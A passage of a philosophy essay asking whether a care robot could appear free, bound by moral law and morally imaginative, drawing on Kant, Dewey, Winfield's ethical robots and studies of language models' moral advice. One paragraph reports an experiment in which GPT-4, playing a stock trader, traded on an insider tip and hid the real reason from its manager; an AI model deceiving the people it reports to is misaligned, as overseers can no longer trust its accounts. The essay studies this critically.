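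The care robot's patient asked it to hide a missed tablet from her daughter. The robot could respond on at least three different maxims:

| What the robot does, and why | If every carer did the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Says that no dose was missed, to stop the daughter worrying | Families stop believing carers, so the lie reassures nobody | Fails |
| Doesn't mention a harmless missed dose, so that the patient keeps her privacy | Families learn that silence tells them little, but patients still have privacy | Passes |
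| Doesn't mention it, so that the daughter will think no dose was missed | Silence no longer suggests that all is well, so it misleads nobody | Fails |

In the last two rows the robot does the same thing for different purposes. The daughter hears nothing in either case, so she can't tell which maxim the robot is acting on, or whether it has one. The patient might be able to tell if the robot told her why it would stay silent.

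### Acting from duty

Kant thought acting morally took more than doing what the moral law requires. He describes a shopkeeper who charges everybody the same price, so that a child can shop there as safely as an adult. The shopkeeper does this because a reputation for honesty is good for business. He acts in line with duty, but not from duty, which would mean being honest because honesty is right. Kant thought the difference was clearest when a person had no other motive. His example is a kind man whose grief has extinguished his sympathy for others, but who makes himself help somebody anyway.

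The manufacturer may have made the care robot truthful only because families would not buy one that lied, but the robot need not share that motive. Parents may raise a child to be honest partly to save themselves embarrassment, and the child can still grow up to value honesty.

The robot would probably seem to act from duty only if honesty could frustrate something it appeared to want. Otherwise, its truthfulness would look like the accuracy of kitchen scales. Suppose the robot seems to want to stay with the patient, who threatens to send it back unless it lies. If it still refuses, it looks rather like Kant's grieving man.

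Kant admitted that no example can prove that somebody acted from duty, because even a person who seems entirely principled may secretly be motivated by fear of disgrace. Coeckelbergh could welcome this point, since it means that observers must judge humans by appearances alone too. But Kant thought that the motive behind an act, even if hidden, gave it moral worth, so he would not have accepted a convincing performance in its place.

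### The freedom of a turnspit

Kant connects the moral law to freedom through autonomy, which means giving oneself the law. Someone who only follows desires or orders is not autonomous. For Kant, a free will can act on a principle that its own reason endorses, whatever the person happens to want, and he argues that this principle can only be the moral law.

In *The Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant rejects a less demanding notion of freedom, in which an action is free if its immediate cause lies inside the agent. By that standard, a clock would be free, since it moves its own hands. Kant calls this notion "a wretched subterfuge". If each of a person's thoughts followed inevitably from earlier events, that person would have only "the freedom of a turnspit", a device that turns meat over a fire by itself once somebody has wound it up. Kant thought it made no difference whether the causes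 were springs or ideas.

He also imagines human beings as automata like those of the French inventor Jacques de Vaucanson, with God as the maker who winds them up. Self-consciousness would make such a being a "thinking automaton", but the being would still be wrong to believe itself free, because the ultimate cause of its actions would lie "in a foreign hand". Many people now suspect much the same of robots.

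These passages seem to support step 3, but Kant thought that observation could never reveal freedom in humans either. He held that everything that happens in time, including every human action, has an earlier cause. If we knew all of a man's motives and circumstances, he said, we could predict his conduct as reliably as an eclipse. He still maintained that the man is free. He distinguished the world as people experience it, which he called appearance, from things as they are in themselves, and placed freedom in the latter. "Appearance" in this sense covers everything anyone could observe, whereas Coeckelbergh uses the word to mean the impression that something makes on people.

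Nobody can observe freedom, so Kant inferred it from the moral law. A man who knows that he ought to have told the truth concludes that he could have. This is the reverse of step 3, which infers a lack of apparent morality from a lack of apparent freedom. If people judged robots as Kant thought they judge themselves, they would conclude that any robot that convincingly treated the law as binding on it was free. Step 2 would then be false of such a robot. Kant's link between law and freedom therefore supports Coeckelbergh's conclusion only if people notice the lack of freedom first.

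Kant had a further argument that depends less on his division of the world in two. A person deciding what to do has to treat the decision as their own, and can't also regard it as caused from outside. Kant held that a being which can act only under this idea of freedom is free for practical purposes, meaning that the same laws bind it as would bind a being proved to be free.

The merely minded care robot explained its lie by mentioning a changed privacy setting. A repairman might have given the same explanation, because the setting was a cause of the robot's behaviour, not a reason for lying. The other robot gave reasons and admitted that it could have acted differently, so it at least talked like something acting under the idea of freedom. A manufacturer could train a robot to talk either way, so the talk doesn't prove that the robot has to think of itself as free. But Coeckelbergh asked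 designers only for the appearance.

### Machines that run the test

Kant's test looks like a procedure, and procedures are what computers are good at. Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, considered three ways in which a machine might carry it out:

- Mere consistency: the machine deduces what to do from the facts and checks for contradictions.
- Commonsense reasoning: the machine draws conclusions that further information can overturn. It might conclude that it should keep a promise, and withdraw this on learning that somebody needs an ambulance.
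- Coherence: the machine deliberates much as people revise their beliefs, looking for a set that fits together.

Checking only for consistency might achieve little, because few people adopt rules that openly contradict themselves. The other two methods are closer to how people think, but a machine using them needs extensive knowledge of ordinary life.

Olson has since worked out a formal logic for the test, in which a maxim combines an action with a purpose. To test a maxim, one supposes that the agent acts on it while also willing that everyone with the same purpose act the same way, then looks for a contradiction. Olson follows philosophers who understand the contradiction practically, so a maxim fails if the action would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone acted on the maxim.

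Olson proves that it is wrong to make a false promise to get travel money, to murder a rival for a job, and to refuse ever to help anybody in order to have more leisure. The logic has no rule against murder. The murder maxim fails because other people want the job too, and if they all acted on the same maxim, one of them would murder the murderer, who could not then hold the job securely. By contrast, a surgeon may cut open a willing patient because operations would still save lives if every surgeon performed them.

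The proofs depend on factual premises, and one is too strong. In the proof about promises, Olson assumes that people believe a promise to repay only if nobody in their world makes false promises. Some borrowers do make false promises, so the premise, taken literally, implies that nobody now believes a promise to repay, but lenders still lend. Olson recognises that promising survives occasional breaches and plans to add notions such as "few" and "most".

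The wording of maxims is a more serious difficulty. Somebody has to formulate them before Olson's system can test them. Olson points out that a murderer who described the deed as destroying a collection of cells might pass the test. The care robot's lie might also pass if the maxim were "I will say something comforting to the daughter." Choosing the honest description takes moral judgement that the logic can't provide.

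McDonald (2022) has a similar worry in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative* about a proposal by Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson to program machines with a logical version of Kantian ethics. Kant also held that we must never treat people merely as means. McDonald objects that such a machine would lack the insight to tell using someone as a means from using them merely as a means. If the care robot asks the daughter to collect a prescription, it uses her as a means to her mother's health, which is fine. If it tricks her into the same errand, it uses her merely as a means, because she had no chance to agree.

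Suppose a clinic ran Olson's logic on an office computer, and it printed a correct proof that lying to the daughter is wrong. The staff could accept that the computer had applied Kant's law without thinking it any freer than their tax software. So if applying the law means working out what it requires, the first half of step 3 is false. Sanwoolu, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, relies on a similar distinction in arguing that Kant's test can guide AI systems that are not moral agents in Kant's sense.

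Coeckelbergh may have meant more than this. Tax software applies tax law to other people's incomes but has no income of its own that it could hide. A robot could seem to hold itself to a law, for instance by refusing to lie to a patient whose approval it appeared to want. It is hard to describe that robot without implying that it could have lied. On this reading step 3 is much more plausible, because seeming bound by a law and seeming free go together. But then a robot that convincingly held itself to the law would seem free as well.

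### Whether anyone should build a Kantian machine

Three years after Powers's proposal, the philosopher Ryan Tonkens argued that building a genuinely Kantian machine would violate Kant's own principles. In *Autonomous Reboot*, White sets out the argument and replies to it.

According to Tonkens, a Kantian moral agent must be free, and so able to act wrongly, but researchers who work on ethical machines want a machine that always acts ethically. Tonkens takes this to mean a machine whose rules determine everything it does. If they built a free machine anyway, Tonkens argues, they would be creating it for their own purposes and so treating it merely as a means. They would also owe it respect and rights like those of humans, which Tonkens assumes they do not want to grant.

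White agrees that the usual aim of machine ethics is anti-Kantian but rejects the conclusion. White holds that Kantian ethics requires people to create fully autonomous machines and that machines of the right kind should have rights.

Tonkens's charge that building a free robot treats it merely as a means seems too quick. People have always had children partly for company or for help on the farm, and they don't treat a child merely as a means if they also care about what the child wants. A robot's maker could in principle care about what the robot wants too. A company that sold, reset and scrapped free robots as it pleased would certainly be guilty, but for how it treated them rather than for building them.

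If a robot only appears to be a Kantian agent, this moral objection largely no longer applies, because the company isn't using anybody. The conflict about purpose remains. Families want a dependable care robot, but a robot that cannot do wrong may not seem to be choosing what is right. White discusses the "moral governor", the roboticist Ronald Arkin's term for preprogrammed guidance that keeps a military robot within rules. White calls the phrase at least oxymoronic in Kantian terms, because an agent governed by something else is not autonomous and therefore not moral.

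But a robot, like a person, can be dependable without looking unfree. Arkin's governor looks mechanical because the robot cannot question the rules.

### Written principles

Developers now give many AI systems principles written in ordinary language. *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022) describes a method that the AI company Anthropic developed for language models. The model drafts an answer, criticises it against a written principle and rewrites it, and the developers train the model on the rewritten answers. The model then judges which of two answers better fits the principles, and the developers use these preferences to train it further. In January 2026 Anthropic published a longer constitution, in which it sets a few absolute prohibitions but mostly explains its reasons and relies on the model's judgement.

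In 2024 Google DeepMind described AutoRT, a system in which a language model proposes tasks for robots to attempt. Its "robot constitution" borrowed from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, beginning with the rule against injuring a human. It also ruled out tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. A care robot could not work under those restrictions, because its job is to look after a person.

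All these principles come from outside the machine, so following them is not yet autonomy by Kant's standard. But children also get their first principles from other people, and they become autonomous by learning to examine them. A robot might also seem autonomous if it could find fault with a rule in its own constitution.

Suppose the manufacturer, hoping to avoid complaints, instructs its care robots to tell every family that all is well. A robot that only follows its rules will do so. Another might refuse on the grounds that nobody could then believe a care robot about anything. The patient would struggle to attribute this refusal to the manufacturer, who wanted the opposite. Olson similarly objects that machines with fixed lists of prohibitions can't criticise the lists, so they can't take part in moral argument about them.

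A constitution that includes the reasons for its rules gives a robot more reasons to use in an argument. It also makes it harder to tell whether the robot's reasons are its own, because the robot can repeat explanations it learned from the manufacturer as if it had thought of them itself. The most telling cases are those in which the robot's reasons lead it to a conclusion the manufacturer did not want.

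### How the reasoning looks to judges

Several researchers have adapted Turing's test to morality by asking people to compare moral answers from humans and machines. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni and colleagues (2024) showed 299 American adults pairs of moral evaluations, one by a human and one by the language model GPT-4. Before learning that a machine was involved, the participants rated GPT-4's answers higher on almost every measure, including how virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy the source seemed.

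The researchers then asked people which answers came from a computer, and people guessed correctly more often than chance. GPT-4 therefore failed the test in Turing's sense. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that people may have recognized its answers because they were too well reasoned.

A year later, *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with a stronger human competitor, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist. American participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the column's. Developers have since replaced both models with much stronger ones.

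These results are evidence against the claim that machines will not seem to know right from wrong. They are weaker evidence about whether a robot would seem to hold itself to a moral law. The participants rated writing about what other people had done or should do. An adviser gives up nothing by recommending honesty to somebody else, so even Kant's shopkeeper, who is honest only out of self-interest, could do it well.

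The raters also judged the words without a robot in front of them. The students who read about robots that behave exactly like humans knew they were judging robots, and saw much less freedom in them. Someone who admires an answer in a blind test might be less impressed after learning that a care robot produced it.

A model's moral advice can also change with the wording of a question, which researchers can see only by asking it in more than one way. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave several models moral dilemmas and varied the wording. Most of the models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so reversing the question could reverse their advice. The human participants did not show this bias.

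A care robot with the same bias might say no when the patient asks whether it should tell her daughter, and no again when she asks whether it should keep the matter from her daughter. It can't act on both answers. From a Kantian point of view, this is worse than an ordinary mistake. Rewording the question changes neither the action nor its purpose, so the maxim is the same, and an answer that depends on the wording can't come from testing the maxim.

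The patient might never notice, because she would normally ask only once. The researchers also traced the biases mainly to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, so developers may be able to remove them. The finding doesn't show that language models must be inconsistent.

### Good reasons and uneven conduct

AI agents also act, and their conduct can fall short of their advice. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) had GPT-4, the same model whose moral evaluations people rated so highly, play a stock trader for a simulated company. The company needed better results, and its management disapproved of insider trading. When the model received an inside tip, it often traded on the tip and then hid the real reason from its manager. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the experiment doesn't show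 how often current agents misbehave.

Kant thought that even a hardened villain recognises the moral law while breaking it and wishes to be a better person, so he would not infer from bad conduct that an agent has no moral law. A human who argues well for honesty and then cheats may be weak-willed, doing what they judge to be wrong. A machine that did the same might look weak-willed too, or its behaviour might suggest that its arguments never influenced its actions.

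How often the machine cheats helps us judge whether it is acting on a principle. Someone who cheats once in a hundred times looks like a person who lapses, while someone who usually cheats hardly seems to have a principle. But a low rate can mislead, because an agent that cheats only when it will benefit resembles the shopkeeper more than it resembles a person struggling with temptation.

The simulated trader's behavior is hard to interpret. It was under pressure, when people tend to give in to temptation, and hiding the tip suggests that it had registered the rule against using the tip. But a thief with no qualms about stealing also hides the theft, only because other people would object.

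What the agent does next would be better evidence of a weak will. Kant describes a man who tries to pass off a wrong act as an oversight but cannot silence "the accuser within". A machine might show something similar if it condemned the cheating before and after doing it, judged itself as strictly as it would judge others, and tried to put things right without being prompted. A machine that fluently defended whatever it had just done would seem to have no moral law. Scheurer and colleagues recorded what the model did, not how it seemed to people, so their experiment can't show which impression observers would form.

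The two impressions have opposite consequences for step 2. Anyone who sees weakness of will in a robot is already treating it as free, because a weak-willed person could have resisted, while someone who sees only a malfunction is not. Suppose the care robot refuses on Monday to lie to the daughter, then lies to her on Thursday when the patient is in tears. If it phones the daughter on Friday to correct the lie, it may seem freer than a robot that had never lied. If it instead explains on Friday, as eloquently as on Monday, why lying was right, the patient may well decide that the reasons it gave on both days meant nothing.

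## Seeming to use moral imagination

A robot that held itself to a rule against lying could still be little help to the patient, who wants to know what to say to her daughter, because the rule excludes one answer without supplying another. Finding a good answer takes moral imagination, which Coeckelbergh thought the standard account had left out. The second half of step 3 is the claim that a robot that seems unfree won't seem to have moral imagination.

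### Trying out an action in thought

Coeckelbergh cites three books for the four abilities that make up moral imagination (foresight, creating options, improvising and taking another's place): his own 2007 book, a 1993 book by the philosopher Mark Johnson, and Fesmire's *John Dewey and Moral Imagination* (2003). Fesmire compares moral imagination to artistic creativity and builds on an older idea about how people decide.

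John Dewey (1922), in *Human Nature and Conduct*, called deliberation "a dramatic rehearsal (in imagination) of various competing possible lines of action." It starts when something stops a person from acting, usually a conflict between a habit and a new impulse. The person then imagines following each one, noticing what they would encounter and how that feels. Dewey thought people learn where a course leads only by following it, but in imagination they can still turn back. The rehearsal ends when the person finds a course that nothing blocks, which is how Dewey defines choice.

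Dewey argued against utilitarians who described deliberation as adding up future pleasures and pains. On his view, a reasonable choice does justice to several competing wants, often by changing each a little. Someone with a single fixed aim also uses imagination, but pictures only what would help achieve it.

*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) summarises Johnson's view that people apply moral concepts creatively to particular situations rather than strictly following abstract rules. They might have to do so in the case of the missed tablet, where honesty and respect for privacy both apply, but neither principle includes asking the clinic whether the patient could take her tablet at dinner.

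Principles can also be bad. Jonathan Bennett, in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), discusses the boy in Mark Twain's novel who travels down the Mississippi with Jim, a runaway slave. Huck grew up among slave owners, and his conscience tells him to turn Jim in, but when he sets out to do it, he finds that he can't. Bennett argues that Huck's sympathy overcame a bad morality, and contrasts him with Heinrich Himmler, who acted on his bad principles despite his sympathy. Huck decides that he is no good at doing right and stops trying, without ever concluding that slavery is wrong.

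Bennett uses "sympathy" to mean fellow-feeling of every sort, which is not the same as imagination. But Huck uses imagination too. He pictures having handed Jim over and realises he would feel just as bad as he does now. When two slave hunters approach, he invents a sick father on the spot and lets them conclude there is smallpox on the raft.

Philosophers disagree about how much credit Huck deserves. James Montmarquet argued that Huck's act was not praiseworthy, because he didn't believe that he ought to help Jim. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) rejects that argument. According to *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975), Bennett thought that sympathy can conflict with good moralities as well as bad ones. A care robot that lied to the daughter because the patient was in tears would be letting sympathy override a good rule. So a robot that breaks its rules out of apparent kindness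 may just look soft rather than morally imaginative.

### Foreseeing consequences

Engineers have built robots that try out actions before taking them. Winfield (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, describes one that his group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory equipped with a "consequence engine". The robot crosses an arena towards a goal, and the engineers tell it where there is a (virtual) hole. A second robot plays a person who can't see the hole and heads straight for it. The first robot then works as follows:

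1. It considers its possible next moves, such as stopping, turning or carrying on.
2. It simulates each move, along with where the person is going.
3. If the person would be equally safe whatever the robot did, it picks a move that is safe for itself.
4. If not, it picks the move that leaves the person least unsafe, even at the risk of a collision.

The robot simulates other people as well as itself, so it can predict the harm that doing nothing would cause. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) points out that these simulations depend on simplifying assumptions about how people move and where they intend to go.

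When one person was in danger, the robot headed them off every time. The engineers then added a third robot to play a second person. In 33 runs, the robot saved both people three times, one of them 16 times and neither 14 times, although it had time to save one. It would start towards one person, notice the other, turn round and arrive too late for both.

*An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) describes a similar system in a NAO, a small humanoid robot. The robot scores each future it simulates. If a person would end up d metres from a dangerous spot, their safety is 1/(1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))), which is about 0.08 at the spot, 0.5 at 25 centimetres and 0.92 at half a metre. If their safety is above 0.75, which means being at least 36 centimetres away, the score also includes the robot's own safety and any order it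 has received. Otherwise the score depends only on the person's safety.

In four experiments, the robot did what its designers intended. It avoided the dangerous spot when left to itself and went there when ordered to. It blocked a person walking towards the spot. When it had been ordered to go elsewhere, it still blocked the person first, then carried out the order.

Vanderelst and Winfield call this "functional imagination" and admit that it is minimal. It is a kind of rehearsal, since the robot simulates actions without carrying them out. But the way it scores them is close to the arithmetic Dewey objected to. The NAO's predictions can't change its goals, whereas a person who thinks an action through may find she no longer wants what she set out to get.

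A visitor to the laboratory would see only one robot stepping in front of another, and a simple reflex to approach anything that moves could look much the same. A robot appears to have foresight when it responds to something that hasn't happened yet, and responds differently when that event becomes more or less likely. Suppose the care robot warns its patient that her daughter will count the tablets on Sunday, and the patient answers that her daughter is abroad until the end of the month. A robot with apparent foresight would drop the warning and perhaps mention Tuesday's blood pressure check instead. If it repeated the warning, the patient would realise that it had only been reciting.

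### Creating new options

The NAO chose from at most five destinations: two tables and three points along the other robot's path. It could not have come up with anything else, such as shouting. Language models can propose options that nobody listed for them, and Choi and colleagues tested how good those proposals are.

The researchers collected 307 moral dilemmas with two options each. Some were adapted from film plots, and others were about decisions that AI systems might face. For 164 of the dilemmas, people wrote two further options, a compromise and a reframing, and models wrote their own versions. For the other 143, only GPT-5 wrote the further options. A compromise uses a definite rule to keep an important aim from each side. A reframing changes what the conflict is about, for instance by including someone both original options ignored.

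The care robot could offer its patient a compromise, such as telling her daughter only if she misses two doses in a row. Or it could reframe the problem by pointing out that she is afraid of going into a nursing home, not of the tablet. She and her daughter could agree now on what would justify discussing nursing homes, so that a missed tablet would no longer be a threat.

The human writers were graduate students or people with graduate degrees, who worked under supervision so that they couldn't use AI. The researchers compared their proposals for 100 cases with those of three models. These are the shares of head-to-head comparisons that each source won:

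| Source | Compromise, overall | Reframing, overall | Reframing, feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 29.3% | 23.7% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5 | 58.0% | 67.7% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2% | 55.2% | 59.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 57.2% | 53.5% | 33.8% |

Expert evaluators also gave GPT-5's reframings 91 out of 100 for moral novelty and the human ones 66.5. Developers have since released much stronger models. This evidence makes it hard to argue that a machine's moral suggestions will seem unimaginative, though the most inventive proposals were not the most practical (last column).

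In the same study, however, people who had to pick one of four options, two original and two new, chose a new option 60.4% of the time when humans had written the new ones and 62.2% when GPT-5 had. The dilemmas differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people were hardly more willing to act on GPT-5's ideas. Fifteen language models given the same task chose the new options 41% of the time when humans had written them and 82% when GPT-5 had, perhaps because the models are biased toward prose that resembles their own.

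The researchers also told the models to look for a further option and explained which kind they wanted. That removes much of what would impress a patient who has asked only whether the robot will keep quiet. To be impressed, she would have to see the robot notice, without a hint from her, that telling and hiding were not the only possibilities. The suggestion would also have to work. If her doctor has already said that this tablet is for mornings only, suggesting that she take it at dinner would be original but wouldn't help her.

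### Improvising

People improvise when a plan fails and they have no time to make another. Suppose the patient and the robot have agreed that she will tell her daughter about the missed tablet herself. The daughter phones an hour early, while her mother is in the bath, and asks the robot whether her mother took the white tablet before or after breakfast. Either answer would be a lie. The robot says that her mother is well and in the bath, that it would rather let her mother talk about her own tablets, and that it will ask her to ring back.

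The robot could also have avoided the lie with a stock reply that it can't discuss medication. But that reply fits any question about tablets, and the daughter would recognise it the second time she heard it. To see the robot as improvising, she would have to notice that her question was unexpected and that the answer fitted it, while the robot kept to its original aim.

Winfield's dithering robot shows how this can go wrong. He had deliberately given it no rule for choosing between two people, partly because he thought ethicists, not engineers, should write such rules. In the runs where it dithered, the robot reacted to each new reading of the situation instead of sticking with its first decision. The later NAO overrides its current behaviour only if the best option scores at least 0.2 more than the next best, so small differences don't make it switch. Vanderelst and Winfield did not test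 it with two people in danger.

One reader of Winfield's post about the dithering robot commented that perhaps robots "do have very human characteristics". Another wrote that competing signals had frozen the robot and that it had no mind to make up. Winfield agreed with the second reader. He said he had taken too much anthropomorphic licence in writing that the robot "changes its mind", and that it has "no choice but to behave the way it is programmed to". Two blog comments are weak evidence, but they suggest that a robot that fumbles an emergency may seem more human to some people than one that handles it smoothly.

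Manufacturers have good reason to restrict improvisation around frail people. In Poulsen, Byford and colleagues' *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Adam Poulsen argues that care robots should adapt to what each patient values, but should make ethical decisions only in predetermined situations. Taken literally, this would rule out the answer to the daughter, because nobody planned for a call during bath time. A manufacturer could instead forbid certain actions, such as lying or concealing a danger, and let the robot improvise within those limits.

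### Taking another's place

The NAO's model of the person it protects consists of four assumptions: people walk in a straight line towards their goal, are less safe the nearer they get to the danger, stop within half a metre of the robot, and like the robot to follow their orders. Vanderelst and Winfield expect that a fuller model could be the hardest part to build, but argue that it need only be as complex as the robot's job. They mention RIBA, a nursing robot that estimates how comfortable a person is while it lifts them out of bed. The care robot has a harder job because it has to deal with a mother's pride and a daughter's worry.

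*Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021) describes a more literal way of taking another's place. One robot simulates an action in its internal model, without performing it, and tells the result to a second robot as a story. The second robot can run the story through its own model as if it were considering the action itself, because the two robots have the same machinery. A robot that used this method to put itself in the daughter's place would therefore learn how a robot would feel about the missed tablet, if robots felt anything, rather than how the daughter would feel.

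Understanding another person's position doesn't make anyone kind. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, demonstrated this with two NAOs and two large buttons on the floor. One robot played a person who had to reach the correct button without knowing which it was. The other knew the answer, predicted where the person was heading, and simulated what would happen if it pointed at a button, went to one or did nothing. By changing a single line of code, the researchers produced three different characters:

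| Robot | What it tries to maximise | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | How well the person does | Points to the correct button if the person is heading for the wrong one |
| Competitive | How well it does itself | Goes to the correct button, whatever the person does |
| Aggressive | How badly the person does | Points to the wrong button if the person is heading for the correct one |

The aggressive robot predicts the person just as well as the ethical one. A care robot could understand its patient perfectly and mention nursing homes every evening because it had worked out that fear makes her take her tablets. So the patient would have to judge the robot by how it uses its understanding. It would look morally imaginative if it grasped something about the daughter that the patient had missed, for example that the daughter would mind the secret more than the tablet, and used this to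 help them both.

Sympathy can also go wrong when it outweighs other attitudes. Dewey thought that it turns into "meddling interference" unless other attitudes balance it, including curiosity, caution and respect for other people's freedom. A robot that identified strongly with the worried daughter might report every missed dose and every bad night. The daughter might find the robot wonderfully sensitive, but her mother would feel spied on.

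It is less clear whether the robot would also have to seem to feel something. People rate language models very low for emotion, yet about half of the heaviest users of AI companions agree that AI cares about their well-being. Coeckelbergh's list requires only putting oneself in the other's place. A doctor can work out how frightening a scanner is for a child without being frightened, and then let the child bring a toy. Most people would call that imaginative. But if the patient thought nothing mattered to the robot, she might suspect it would drop her interests as soon as the manufacturer wanted something else.

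### A criterion without a test

Some philosophers want to require moral imagination of machines that make moral decisions. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, makes it one of ten criteria for judging systems built on language models. Brophy assumes these systems are not moral agents and asks only whether they behave as a good moral agent would. The criterion covers finding creative and ethically sound answers to new dilemmas, considering marginalised perspectives, overcoming biases in the training data and, ideally, criticising bad norms.

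Brophy uses Huckleberry Finn to show how demanding moral imagination is. A model trained on texts from the slave-owning South might condemn Huck for helping Jim, as Huck's conscience does, but a morally imaginative one would see past what it had learned. Brophy also imagines a driverless bus that has to tell a playful shove between friends from a menacing one between strangers, and recognise that a woman is vulnerable to her abusive husband even where local custom tolerates the abuse.

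Brophy leaves measuring moral imagination to future work. He expects it to require qualitative judgements of how a system handles new ethical problems. His supplementary material uses ChatGPT-4o's responses to the bus scenarios to illustrate the criteria, but does not score the model against them.

The comparison by Choi and colleagues comes closer to a measurement. They define moral imagination as identifying new courses of action and anticipating the benefits and harms, which covers two of Coeckelbergh's four abilities. Their test leaves out improvisation, since the writers submitted finished proposals and received no replies. It tests the ability to take another's place only indirectly, for example when experts judged whether the people involved would cooperate. The researchers say that good written proposals don't establish effective moral problem solving.

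The study also doesn't test the harder part of Brophy's criterion. The researchers wanted ethically defensible options, and presumably judged them by present-day standards. Huck's problem was that everybody around him had the wrong standards. If a robot saw past our standards, many observers might think it was simply mistaken.

### Whether imagination has to look free

Step 3 is weakest for foresight. Winfield describes how his robot predicts what will happen to people, and also says that it has no choice about what it does. He evidently sees no conflict between the two. Creating options need not suggest freedom either, at least when the options are for somebody else. A reader can admire a model's way out of a dilemma without wondering whether the model could have done otherwise.

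Improvisation is harder to separate from free will. If the robot deals well with a phone call that nobody planned for, people will find it hard to believe that somebody is controlling it, and they see more free will in a machine that its makers can't control. Apparent sympathy may have a similar effect, since people who attribute more emotion to a robot also tend to attribute more free will to it.

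Dewey's account suggests an even closer connection. If choosing is just how a rehearsal ends, a robot that appears to rehearse will also appear to choose. Suppose the robot appears to be drawn to telling the lie for the patient's sake, to imagine the daughter finding out, and to settle on another plan. An observer who accepts this description has already accepted that the robot chose.

This supports Coeckelbergh's view that freedom and imagination go together, but it makes his prediction less certain. He expected a robot's apparent lack of freedom to keep it from seeming imaginative, but its apparent imagination could equally make it seem free. Which of these happens may depend on how people encounter the robot. The daughter knows from the start that it is a machine, and might take its suggestion about the clinic for a feature the company added. Her mother has argued with it every morning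 for a year and may no longer think about the company.

Researchers could test this by showing people two versions of a robot, one that picks from two given options and one that invents a third, and asking how free each seems. They could then vary whether the manufacturer can steer the robot and ask how imaginative it seems. If Coeckelbergh is right, the manufacturer's control should affect people's answers a good deal.

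### Recombining other people's ideas

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that the robot imagines nothing. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which surely includes many accounts of families arguing about pills. On this view, when the robot suggests asking the clinic, it is only combining pieces of other people's ideas.

One reply is that the patient can't tell the difference. She hears a suggestion that is new to her and fits her situation, just as she would from a nurse who had read it in a textbook. This reply is nearly enough for a theory about appearances.

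Another reply is that humans recombine too. Dewey wrote admiringly of the "eliminations and recombinations" people make as they deliberate about a possible course of action. Brophy answers the related charge of "moral fakery" similarly, citing psychological research which suggests that people often decide first and find their reasons afterwards.

This reply is weaker, because Dewey's deliberator recombines her own habits and impulses and has to live with the result. Huck was drawing on weeks with Jim on a raft, whereas a language model draws on text about other people's lives and loses nothing if the daughter stops speaking to her mother. But an observer may never notice these differences in where the material comes from and what is at stake.

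In the clinic's waiting room, the patient might meet a man with the same model of robot and learn that his had made the same suggestion about dinner in the same words. The suggestion would then look like something the robot says to everybody, rather than an idea about her and her daughter. Two nurses from the same college might also give identical advice in their first week, but by the end of a year each nurse's advice would probably have changed to suit her patient. The robots' advice would have to change in the same way for them to keep seeming to use moral imagination.

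## Whether a convincing appearance makes a robot answerable

Suppose the care robot keeps this up for years, and its patient comes to see it as free, thoughtful and kind. One week she stops taking her blood pressure tablets because they make her dizzy, and she asks the robot not to tell anyone. The robot argues with her, fails to persuade her and keeps quiet, because it thinks the decision is hers. That Friday she has a stroke. The robot tells her daughter that it could have phoned and chose not to.

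Coeckelbergh would say that the daughter may hold the robot responsible, whatever goes on inside it, because it appears to be a moral agent. Coeckelbergh wants people to ask next whether the robot appears to share this virtual responsibility with others, who here might include the manufacturer and the patient.

### Virtual blame and punishment

If virtual responsibility leads to anything, it should lead to virtual blame and punishment. Coeckelbergh thinks a rebuke may be enough. If the daughter tells the robot it should have phoned, and the robot looks wretched, she has blamed it in the only sense he thinks appropriate. Punishment would also have to make the robot appear to suffer. He argues that a merely symbolic punishment would not be enough, because it presupposes a link to something real, and nobody could be sure of that link.

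Coeckelbergh explains how people could punish a robot but doubts that they should. Retributivists hold that wrongdoers deserve to suffer in proportion to what they did. He finds this hard to justify even for humans, though he thinks the philosopher Ted Honderich can explain its appeal, because punishment satisfies a grievance. The robot's apparent misery might satisfy the daughter's grievance without hurting anyone, but that is an advantage only if satisfying such feelings is good. Consequentialists justify punishment by its benefits, such as preventing crime. Coeckelbergh thinks the evidence for these benefits is weak for humans and no better for robots, and he fears that staged punishments would help to dehumanise society. He adds that people should be more careful about punishing one another, since courts judging humans must also rely on appearances.

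He may be too pessimistic about the benefits of blame. A robot that learns might phone the family next time because the daughter rebuked it. But the benefit then comes from the change in its behaviour, and its wretched look adds nothing. The daughter can demand that the robot explain itself and act differently without wanting to see it suffer.

### Doing harm without being responsible

Floridi and Sanders would count some machines as moral agents without requiring a convincing appearance. They require only interactivity (responding to a stimulus), autonomy (changing state without one) and adaptability (changing the rules by which the state changes). An email filter could meet all three if it sorts messages as they arrive, empties the junk folder every night, and revises its rules when the user moves a message out of that folder. If it deletes a letter inviting the patient for a scan, Floridi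 and Sanders could call it the source of a moral evil and "accountable" for it, but not responsible, because responsibility also requires the right intentional states. They don't require free will for moral agency, and they allow that dogs can be moral agents.

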